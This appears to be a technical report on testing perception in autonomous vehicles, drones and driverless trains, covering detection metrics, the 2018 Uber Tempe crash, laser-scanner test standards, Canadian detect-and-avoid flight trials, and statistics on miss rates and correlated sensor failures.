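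Evidence on whether such metrics predict safe driving is mixed. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in a complete simulated self-driving system. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as orientation and speed, predicted driving performance better than average precision did. The paper also warned against relying only on planner-based metrics. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) studied models that also plan the driving and found an even weaker link between scores on recordings and results in simulation than earlier studies had. In simulation, unlike on a recording, a small error changes where the car goes next and can lead to further errors.

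Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report better results for a score that checks whether the detected box covers the real object, as seen from the car, and isn't too far away. Combined with the nuScenes score, it had a correlation of 0.93 with collision rates in simulation, compared with 0.70 for mAP. When they trained a driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its standard detection score also fell slightly. They measured this on recorded drives, where other traffic can't react to the car's plan. In aviation, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, trained an aircraft detector using a similar idea and cut collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline system.

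These scores are useful for choosing and improving detectors. Simulating the whole system gives better evidence for a requirement, because it includes the consequences of an error and nobody has to guess the right weights in advance.

### Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV testing Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct how it had perceived her.

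| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
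| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The system detected her from about 350 feet away, when the SUV was travelling at 44 miles per hour. At full braking, the SUV needed 2.1 seconds to stop. That left about 3.5 seconds to confirm the track and decide, far more than in the car example above. The system would have met a requirement for detection range alone.

The software made little use of those seconds because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. With only one position, it usually treated the object as stationary. If a label lasted long enough, the software predicted movement typical of that label, such as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" travelling along its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about the width of a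 lane in three seconds, so software that had kept her positions could have detected that she was crossing without classifying her.

Perception has to estimate how things move as well as where they are. By that definition, perception failed here, because the software repeatedly treated a walking person as stationary. The fault could also be classed as a prediction error, since the sensors worked and the system tracked her until impact but predicted her path wrongly. Either way, a requirement that covered only detection would have missed it. A better one would require the system to estimate the speed and direction of any nearby object reasonably accurately within a second of first detecting it, and to keep that estimate when the object's label changes.

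Perception also contributed to the delay in braking. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the system still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if it could prevent the collision entirely. When the emergency began, the SUV was roughly 22 metres from her and needed about 21 to stop at the braking rate that police measured on that road. With immediate hard braking, the impact speed would have been about 19 miles per hour instead of 39, even if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond.

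The crash also involved failures outside perception. The human operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

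Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This is good evidence that the changes fix this case, but weaker evidence that they would work for other unusual pedestrians, since Uber already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

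## Testing perception independently against a known truth

Uber tested its repairs in its own simulation. In an independent test, someone other than the developer places an object in front of the sensor, records its true position and compares that with the system's output. Such tests are routine for one kind of device, the safety laser scanner.

### The black cylinder

A safety laser scanner sweeps an infrared beam around a robot or driverless truck and times the reflections. If anything enters a set zone, the scanner signals the machine to stop. The latest edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these devices, IEC 61496-3 (IEC, 2025), requires the maker to state the smallest object the scanner can detect, which must be between 30 and 200 millimetres across. For a scanner that works in a flat plane, the test object is a cylinder of that diameter. The cylinder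 must be very black, with a reflectance of 1.6 to 2.0%, according to *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from Acktar, which sells test surfaces. IEC based the minimum reflectance on people's clothing.

The scanner must send its stop signal whenever the cylinder is anywhere in the detection zone, still or moving. Distance measurements scatter a little, so the maker must also specify a tolerance zone around the detection zone, wide enough to achieve the required probability of detection inside the detection zone. A tester can check part of this by geometry. In one design that IEC describes, neighbouring beams are no farther apart than half the cylinder's diameter, so at least one complete beam hits it. For a 70-millimetre cylinder five metres away, that means a beam every 0.4 degrees.

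This works because the cylinder is close to the hardest case. A scanner that detects a thin black cylinder at five metres will also detect a thicker or paler object at that distance, so one test covers nearly every trouser leg in the factory. IEC notes an exception for mirror-like surfaces, which can reflect the beam away from the scanner. It also helps that the scanner supplies its own light and doesn't have to recognise what it detects, and that the machine can nearly always stop safely.

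ISO 3691-4, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for driverless industrial trucks, also controls the trucks' surroundings. The final draft of the current edition sets requirements for preparing the area where the trucks operate, and excludes public spaces, public roads and extreme climates (ISO, 2023). The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the classification of each zone depends partly on whether the truck's detection of people is active there. For scanners, ISO 3691-4 draws on IEC 61496-3, which does not cover outdoor use or any task that requires complex classification of objects.

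Even indoors, which object is hardest to detect depends on the sensor. The 2005 US standard for driverless trucks specified two test cylinders, one 200 millimetres across and 600 long, lying at any angle in the truck's path, and one 70 across and 400 high, standing upright. In *Time of Flight Sensors Experiments Towards Vehicle Safety Standard Advancements*, Bostelman and Shackleford noted that the standard didn't specify a surface covering. They tested laser and sonar sensors on various coverings and shapes at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The laser scanner detected a lying cylinder turned by 15 degrees, whether its covering was white, grey or black, but the sonar got no echo when the cylinder was turned by about that much or more. They recommended adding a flat panel to the standard, which had three test pieces by the time ASTM (2022) compiled a wider set of reference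 objects for indoor vehicles.

### Why there is no such object outdoors

A camera with a learned detector has no obvious hardest case. A white aircraft may stand out against a forest and disappear against a cloud, while a dark one does the opposite. A larger aircraft is usually easier to detect, but the background also matters: AirTrack missed more aircraft below the horizon than above it. Testers would therefore have to standardise the sky, the ground and the light as well as the aircraft.

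Road engineers use typical objects instead. ISO (2020) specifies a dummy bicyclist that matches a human rider in shape, movement and reflection, and ISO (2025) specifies a dummy for motorcycles and similar vehicles, with separate requirements for different types of sensor. The truck-test protocol of Euro NCAP, a European vehicle-safety rating programme, uses adult, child and bicyclist dummies and cites the ISO standards for all three (Euro NCAP, 2024). These dummies make tests repeatable, but a truck that brakes for the adult dummy may still miss someone in a wheelchair. A test also needs more than a specified object. ISO (2021), which covers dummy cars, doesn't set the speeds and positions for a test or the performance needed to pass.

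Makers of outdoor robots have less to work with. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a safety test of a park-cleaning robot that detects people with a depth camera and a bumper. The testers represented a squatting person with a cylinder 50 centimetres high and 30 across, covered in denim or a thick cotton cloth. This improvised target is sensible, but it doesn't test whether the camera would detect a child lying in long grass. IEC (2023) offers guidance on choosing representative physical properties for each type of sensor, so that results are at least comparable.

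### Three sensors on one helicopter

In aviation, testers can check sensors against real aircraft. In 2020, Transport Canada started a project in which drone companies flew their own tests and sent the data to Canada's National Research Council (NRC). The tests were too inconsistent for a good comparison. *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (Ellis and Jennings, 2024) describes the next trials. The NRC mounted three sensors on one of its own helicopters, which stood in for a drone, so that all three sensors would face the same aircraft at the same moment.

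The sensors were two radars, Echodyne's EchoFlight and Fortem's R20i, and Iris Automation's Casia X camera system. The intruder was either a small helicopter or a Harvard, a propeller-driven trainer with a slightly larger wingspan than a Cessna 172. Accurate inertial navigation systems on the host helicopter and both intruders provided the ground truth.

Getting two aircraft to nearly collide on purpose is hard because they have to reach the same point at the same time. iCollide, a phone application written by the NRC, calculated where and when the two paths should cross, then showed the intruder's pilot how far off course the aircraft was and how much to speed up or slow down. The intruder passed over or under the helicopter at the end of the run. Between May 2022 and January 2023, the crews flew 80 intercepts in under 15 hours, including crossing and head-on approaches, deliberate misses,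 and low passes towards the helicopter while it hovered. Visibility was always at least 10 nautical miles, and no intruder approached out of a low sun, so the tests measured performance in good conditions.

| | Casia X (camera) | EchoFlight (radar) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts analysed | 77 | 49 |
| Missed | 22 | 10 |
| Missed above the horizon | 2 of 59 | 9 of 35 |
| Missed below the horizon | 18 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
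| False detections | 0 | 2,812 |
| Range at first detection, average (metres) | 1,103 | 1,990 |
| Range at first detection, standard deviation (metres) | 456 | 1,019 |
| Time left at first detection, average (seconds) | 22 | 43 |
| Time left at first detection, standard deviation (seconds) | 14 | 40 |
| Distance error, standard deviation (metres) | 225 | 12 |
| Horizontal direction error, standard deviation (degrees) | 0.6 | 8.9 |

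(The published breakdown accounts for only 20 of the camera's 22 misses and 43 of the radar's 49 intercepts.)

The camera never detected an aircraft below the horizon. It also never raised a false alarm, and Ellis and Jennings suspect that tuning it to avoid false alarms made it worse at detecting aircraft against the ground. The radar detected aircraft about equally well against the ground and the sky, but it reported thousands of objects that weren't aircraft, many of them reflections from the ground.

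Average detection ranges were close to the makers' specifications, but the average is a poor guide because it leaves out aircraft the sensor never detected and hides large differences between intercepts. At a closing speed of 85 metres per second, the camera's average range gives 13 seconds of warning, while a detection one standard deviation closer gives less than eight. Across all the sensors, Ellis and Jennings put the average time left at 20 to 40 seconds, which they consider low if a remote pilot must decide what to do.

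The two sensors had opposite weaknesses. One had a direction error of 8.9 degrees, which at two kilometres shifts the intruder's estimated position about 310 metres sideways. The camera measured direction far better but often misjudged distance by hundreds of metres, so combining the two could give a better position than either alone.

### The makers' replies

The NRC showed the makers their results before publication. Iris Automation was pleased and said the findings matched its own evaluations. It called poor detection against the ground a known limitation of vision systems and said newer software had improved it significantly. The trials used a version from May 2022, and the company had released a much later one by the time Ellis and Jennings published. The independent result therefore applies to old software, and the evidence for the improvement comes from the maker.

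Echodyne objected to the radar's settings. On several flights the NRC had let it scan as far as 24 degrees below the horizontal, while the company recommends 5 to 10 degrees for this use. The NRC had also left the minimum confidence for reporting a track at 20% instead of 70% or more, and had not masked out the ground. Ellis and Jennings answer that they preferred extra false detections to missing a real aircraft, because flight time was limited and they could remove the false ones afterwards. That is a reasonable way to find out what a radar can detect, but they acknowledge that they did not consider how the settings might have affected its tracking of real aircraft, so the 10 misses may not be typical of a well-adjusted EchoFlight.

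The NRC left out Fortem's detailed results at the company's request. The program that recorded data from Fortem's radar sometimes lost its connection, probably because of a loose cable, vibration and a failure to reconnect automatically. The NRC got data from only 45 of 79 test points, and some flights used unsuitable settings. The request is understandable, since the data might have reflected a bad cable more than the radar's performance, but the public learned little about one of the three products.

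### A sensor and its installation

Ellis and Jennings conclude that nobody can assess such a sensor separately from its installation. On three flights in August 2022, a typing error in EchoFlight's settings stopped it from tracking anything below an elevation of five degrees, and the NRC had to discard the data. Both Casia X and EchoFlight rely on the host aircraft for its position and orientation. If the orientation is wrong by two degrees, an otherwise accurate detection at two kilometres is off by 70 metres. Small drones often carry cheap gyroscopes, so the same sensor could perform worse on them than it did on the NRC's well-equipped helicopter.

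A certificate for the sensor alone would therefore prove less than a certificate for a laser scanner does. It could show that the sensor works when installed properly, but the company that builds it into a drone would still have to show that it had installed the sensor properly. Ellis and Jennings recommend flying a representative aircraft past the finished drone, partly because they worry that installers will adjust radars to suppress false alarms and cause them to miss real aircraft. They also want a separate risk ratio for each combination of drone, sensor and airspace. That is expensive for a small manufacturer, but the August flights show that a single wrong setting can stop a working radar from detecting aircraft.

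### When the truth is wrong

Errors in the truth data can make a sensor look better or worse than it is, and timing errors are easy to make. The NRC stamped each radar message with its arrival time. If a message took a quarter of a second to arrive, an aircraft closing at 85 metres per second would be 21 metres nearer by then, and the comparison would show an error larger than the radar's typical distance error. Reliable Robotics, a US company that develops remotely piloted aircraft, had a related problem in 2025 when it tested ground radars that send tracks to an aircraft. It suggested that standards should cover how to synchronise ground and airborne clocks.

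Testers with a position log still have to decide what counts as a miss. In two of the Canadian intercepts, the host helicopter was flying partly sideways and the intruder was outside the camera's view. The NRC left both out of the camera's score. This is a fair way to score the camera, but a drone with the same camera would also have failed to see the intruder. A radar may also correctly detect a passing aircraft that carries none of the testers' instruments, and unless someone checks, that detection will be counted as a false alarm.

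The NRC also used the truth data to decide which of EchoFlight's tracks belonged to the intruder. Its software kept tracks that were close to the known position and discarded the rest. Ellis and Jennings are open about this and explain that a drone in service couldn't do it. The radar's detection ranges therefore show what it could achieve if other software filtered out the false tracks without losing the real ones. (All these comparisons need a system that reports positions, which some end-to-end driving models do not.)

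### From a few flights to many simulated ones

Eighty intercepts are too few to estimate a risk ratio, but, like the 279 scripted encounters for ACAS X, they can show whether a simulation matches reality. Engineers could measure how the detection range of a sensor such as Casia X varies, build that variation into a model and run the model through a million encounters.

The result depends heavily on how much of the variation the model includes. Suppose a drone must detect an intruder by the time it is 850 metres away, which leaves ten seconds at a closing speed of 85 metres per second. The table shows how often the camera would do so as the model becomes more realistic.

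| What the simulated camera includes | Detections in time |
|---|---|
| Average range only (1,103 metres) | 100% |
| Also the variation in range | 71% |
| Also the misses above the horizon | 69% |
| Also no detections below the horizon, with a quarter of intruders there | 52% |

(The calculation assumes that ranges follow a bell curve, which Ellis and Jennings caution may not be true.)

Engineers can also simulate images and feed them to the real detection software, which can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to include in a statistical model. But the test depends on how realistic the images are. If the simulator draws the air too clear or leaves out glare, aircraft will be too easy to find. An image that looks right to a person is weak evidence of realism, because a neural network may respond to details that people ignore. A better check is to recreate real flights in the simulator and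 see whether the software detects and misses the aircraft at the same moments in both.

For either kind of simulation, the validation flights should be different from the ones used to build the model, or the comparison will only show that the model reproduces the data it was built from. The simulation should also match the flight data separately for each important condition, because errors above and below the horizon could cancel out in an average.

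Some failures can't be modelled accurately because their cause is unknown. Reliable Robotics found that its radars sometimes lost an aircraft at distances where they had tracked others without difficulty, and it couldn't work out why. Engineers can add random dropouts to a simulation at the rate they observed, but they can't tell whether the real dropouts are random or happen mostly on the approach to a runway.

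The UN's automated-driving rules allow for virtual tests as well as physical ones. According to a summary of the spring 2026 drafting papers by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the draft guidance includes a framework for judging the credibility of simulations. Under an explanation proposed by the European Commission, assessors may run confirmatory tests virtually if they are within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. These tests may take place inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. However, makers collect most of their real data inside the domain, so a simulator is usually least proven just beyond the boundary. An assessor who wants to know what a car does when fog becomes too thick should ask for some real fog data before trusting the virtual result.

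### Who should do the testing

Makers do most testing themselves, and an authority reviews the evidence. They know how to configure their products and can run far more test hours than a government laboratory. They can also be candid about poor results. Reliable Robotics designed and ran its 2025 tests under a contract with the FAA, and reported that the collision avoidance software gave appropriate guidance in only 67.7% of the encounters it considered. The guidance came too late in 25.8% of the encounters where the aircraft needed to act. But the contract was for data to help improve technical standards, so the company had less to lose from a poor result than if it had been seeking approval. An auditor also can't easily tell from a maker's report which encounters the maker chose not to fly.

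Accredited laboratories suit tests with an agreed procedure, such as the one for laser scanners. IEC writes the standard for these devices but leaves certification to independent bodies. Its drafting group recommended a review by independent experts because it considered the technology complex, and warned that without a high level of confidence the devices would be unsuitable for safety uses. For automated cars, the European Commission's proposed guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for the competence and impartiality of laboratories, but does not require accreditation under it. Accreditation would make measurements more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that the laboratory had tested the right situations, which is the harder problem outdoors.

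In the Canadian trials, a public body chose the encounters, recorded the ground truth and computed the results. This is the most independent arrangement, and it exposed a weakness below the horizon that an average detection range would have concealed. However, the testers knew the radars less well than the manufacturers did, changed settings during the campaign and let a participant withhold its results.

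Dividing the work would avoid most of these problems. The maker would install and adjust the system, then freeze its settings. An outside body would choose the encounters, keep the truth data and compute the scores, and everyone would agree beforehand to publish the results, good or bad. Echodyne could then not have blamed the settings, and Fortem could not have withdrawn after a bad result. Test equipment would still sometimes fail, and the testers would then repeat the affected flights.

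### Tuning to the test

Makers are tempted to prepare for any test they know in advance. This does little harm with the black cylinder, because preparing for the hardest case improves protection in the factory.

Good results with road dummies don't guarantee that a learned detector will recognise people. The dummies' shapes and surfaces are public, so a maker can add thousands of pictures of them to its training data. The car will then recognise the dummies very reliably, but it may be no better at recognising people. This can happen without any cheating, because engineers naturally work on the cases that fail in their tests.

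Keeping the whole test secret would prevent this, but makers wouldn't know what they had to achieve, and other laboratories couldn't repeat the result. A workable compromise is to publish the range of conditions and have the outside body draw the particular cases at random after the maker has frozen its software. For test flights of an aircraft detector, the range might cover several types of aircraft, all directions of approach, and backgrounds from open sky to ploughed fields.

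Repeated tests also need new cases. If Iris Automation tested its newer software in the same area near Ottawa, with the same helicopter and the same Harvard, a good score below the horizon would be encouraging. The same score would be much stronger evidence if the test were flown over a landscape and against an aircraft that the company had not used in development.

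## How much testing shows that misses are rare

Suppose a camera system detects the aircraft in all 80 of its test encounters, the same number as in the Canadian trials. It might still miss 3 aircraft in every 100, because a system with that miss rate has about a 9% chance of detecting all 80. A perfect result over so few encounters could easily be luck.

### The rule of three

If a system misses each aircraft with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the harder a clean record is to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line where that chance falls to 5%, which gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the record:

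(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is 2.996 rounded up, the same constant as in Andrews's formula for haze, which also uses a 5% threshold. After 80 clean encounters, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3.7%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters. At the Canadian crews' pace of 80 intercepts in 15 hours, that would take about 5,600 hours of flying.

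A single miss raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000, and two misses raise it to 63,000. Higher confidence also requires more encounters. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate that the factor of 3 rises to 9.2 for 99.99% confidence.

A system that meets the requirement can still fail the test. A detector that misses 1 aircraft in 20,000 misses at half the allowed rate, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance, a detector would have to miss no more than about 1 in 285,000.

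### What counts as one trial

A camera running at eight frames per second takes 200 pictures of an aircraft during a 25-second approach, so 150 approaches produce 30,000 pictures. These don't count as 30,000 independent tests in the formula, because the pictures from one approach show the same aircraft in the same light against much the same background. If the system misses a dark aircraft against a forest in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

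Misses should be counted per encounter, and an encounter is a miss if the system has no usable track by the time it needs one. After 150 encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2% at 95% confidence, which is far too high to show that misses are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues use a looser rule for cars, assuming that pictures taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. This may be reasonable for the road scene as a whole, but it would count a car's approach to a pedestrian from 50 metres away as five independent trials, even though all five involve the same person in the same clothes.

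Even separate encounters can share a cause of failure. The Canadian camera missed all 18 aircraft below the horizon, and after the first few misses the rest were predictable. Eighty encounters over one landscape in one week provide less evidence than 80 independent ones. Testers learn more from each flight if they vary the place, the weather and the aircraft.

### Miles, hours and years

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind for cars in 2016. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' summary, it takes hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres to show that automated cars drive better than people. The distance is so large because deaths are rare. Germany had 4 deaths per billion kilometres driven in 2019, or one per 250 million. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

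Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated what it would take to test perception alone. In their most favourable case, the public wants automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, perception is allotted half of the permitted risk, and testers label one picture for every ten metres driven. The test would then require 1.5 trillion pictures. At five minutes per picture and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

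Fleets have since driven far enough to answer part of the question. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles (161 million kilometres) without a human driver. At the German rates, human drivers would have had 0.6 deaths and about 82 injuries over that distance. Even zero deaths would therefore show little, but 82 injuries are enough to reveal a large difference. A fleet several times larger could settle the question for deaths too. A fair comparison would use human crash rates on the same streets.

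Such mileage is evidence about driving as a whole. If a car fails to notice a pedestrian who then jumps back, the kilometre still counts as safe. The software also changes during testing, so kilometres driven with an older version count only if the new version is no worse.

Drones and ships benefit much less. Delivery drones fly most of their kilometres with no other aircraft nearby, and if a drone misses a silent one that passes at a distance, nobody records the miss. Autonomous cargo ships are few, and they differ in their sensors and routes. A ship that met ten vessels a day would need eight years to collect 30,000 encounters, and someone would have to keep an independent record of every vessel it met.

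Direct testing is impractical for the most demanding reliability targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of software with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per ten billion hours on average. Waiting for a failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

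They also asked whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Developers who retrain a detector after each miss face a similar problem because, strictly speaking, each retraining resets the count of clean encounters to zero.

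### When two sensors miss together

Using redundant sensors may reduce the testing needed. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 aircraft in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same aircraft 1 time in a million. A tester could then check each sensor with a few thousand encounters and multiply the miss rates, instead of running three million encounters on the pair.

If the misses are correlated, the formula has a second term. For two sensors with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

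P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.001 and ρ at 0.1, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.0000999. Their sum is about 1 in 10,000, which is about 100 times what it would be under independence.

| Correlation | Chance that the radar misses an aircraft the camera has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
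| 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

Bad weather alone can correlate two sensors' misses enough to matter. Suppose 1% of encounters take place in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 5% of aircraft, and that each misses 0.05% the rest of the time. Each sensor then misses about 1 in 1,000 aircraft overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, and the overall correlation is only 0.024, both sensors miss the same aircraft about 1 time in 40,000, nearly always in the rain.

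*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) argues for testing sensors separately. Its target is one dangerous perception error per billion hours of driving. It proposes three subsystems that use different technologies to judge whether a situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. Two subsystems may fail together up to c times as often as they would if they were independent. The chance of a dangerous miss or a dangerous false alarm is then at most 6cp², where p is each subsystem's error rate. If c is small, an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per subsystem is enough, so the developer needs on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

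The argument depends on c, which is roughly 1 + ρ/p. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the correlation ρ is 0.1, c is about 10,000, and the bound is about 6,000 times the target. The argument requires a lower correlation when the subsystems are more reliable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting a small c. Rain and fog hamper cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects interfere with radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to make the camera miss objects and the lidar detect objects that aren't there. Their argument about radar is sound for these examples, but the one about lidar is weaker because fog can make lidar miss objects too.

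Sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to physics. Possenti and colleagues point out that a software fault can freeze or delay data before the system combines it. A calibration fault can shift where the system places objects while every sensor appears to work normally.

The amount of testing needed also depends on the system's architecture. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) observes that the usual design combines cameras, radar and lidar into a single picture of the world. The sensors' views overlap, but the system relies on all of them, so it has no independent check on that picture. The paper proposes two complete sensing subsystems, each able to run the car alone. These would share less software, but rain could still affect both at once.

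### Measuring independence

The classic experiment on assumed independence tested programs rather than sensors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities work separately, each writing a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

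Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One version with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

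Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem. They said their result meant that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main finding.

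Neural networks can share mistakes in the same way. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and found a correlation of 0.71 between their errors. Training the networks on different data reduced it to 0.58, while changing their structure had little effect. The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, so when one was confidently wrong, the other usually was too. In another experiment, the networks were given views of a three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a crude stand-in for different sensors, and the correlation fell to about 0.25. At that level, two sensors that each miss 1 in 1,000 would both miss about 1 in 4,000.

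These were small classifiers on toy data, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, radar and lidar. Real sensors may do much better. In the Canadian trials, the camera missed every aircraft below the horizon and the radar missed only one of eight, so their misses may even have been negatively correlated, but eight encounters are far too few to estimate the correlation.

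Collecting enough encounters is the main obstacle. To treat two sensors as nearly independent, a tester has to show that the correlation between their misses is about as small as each sensor's miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about 2.7/P encounters, where P is the target probability that both sensors miss together. Testing the pair directly takes 3/P. For a target of 1 in a million, showing near-independence takes about 2.7 million encounters, compared with 3 million for testing the pair directly.

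A smaller test can be badly misleading. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, while two fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure and might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of several hundred.

Redundancy is a good reason to expect fewer misses, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of the combined system. Even if the correlation between two sensors' misses is just 0.1, the second sensor catches only about 90% of what the first one misses.

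### A driverless freight train

A railway example shows how the independence assumption can affect a calculation. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assesses a design for freight trains that run at up to 120 kilometres per hour with no staff on board. The target allows the system to report an obstructed track as clear at most once in ten million hours. A passenger train would have a stricter target because a collision would endanger more people.

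The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The two channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle or a degraded view twice a day.

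| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One module misses | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Dangerous misses per hour, one module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dangerous misses per hour, three modules | 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

(For one module, the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own formula. The final result is unaffected.)

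The result is almost 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the design could already meet the target with cameras alone.

But the calculation multiplies the six channels' miss rates, which is valid only if the channels miss obstacles independently. Suppose 1 obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to all six, such as a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast at dusk. The rate of dangerous misses becomes 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 80 times the limit. The system stays within the limit only if such obstacles make up less than about 1 in 830,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 2.5 million obstacles.

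Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that they must justify the independence of a module's two channels, and they propose a test for it. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision. A standard statistical test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related, and if they are, the developers retrain or restructure the network. But two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could lead developers to change channels that work correctly. Two channels could also rely on different parts of an image and still both fail in poor light. Comparing which obstacles each channel missed would be a more direct check. Gleirscher and colleagues also expect at least one channel to recognise an image ruined by fog or snow and stop the train, but this does not cover thinner fog that hides only distant obstacles.

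They also propose a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to detect. Developers group images that the network treats alike into classes, then draw random pictures of obstacles from a large database until every known class has turned up. They keep drawing until an unknown class of a given frequency would very probably have appeared too. By the rule of three, if a class makes up 1 in 1,000 pictures, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The method can only find obstacles pictured in the database.

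As the paper acknowledges, the European railway standard allows this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, not for software or training faults. That restriction seems wise, given what happened to the 27 programs. False alarms are also a practical drawback of the design. If each of the six channels raised one per 100 hours, the train would stop needlessly about every 17 hours.

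### Choosing hard cases on purpose

The other way to reduce testing is to concentrate it where misses are likely. Katz and colleagues note that estimating a one-in-a-billion chance of a near collision takes billions of ordinary simulated encounters. Engineers can reduce that number with importance sampling, the method of oversampling and reweighting already used to estimate risk ratios.

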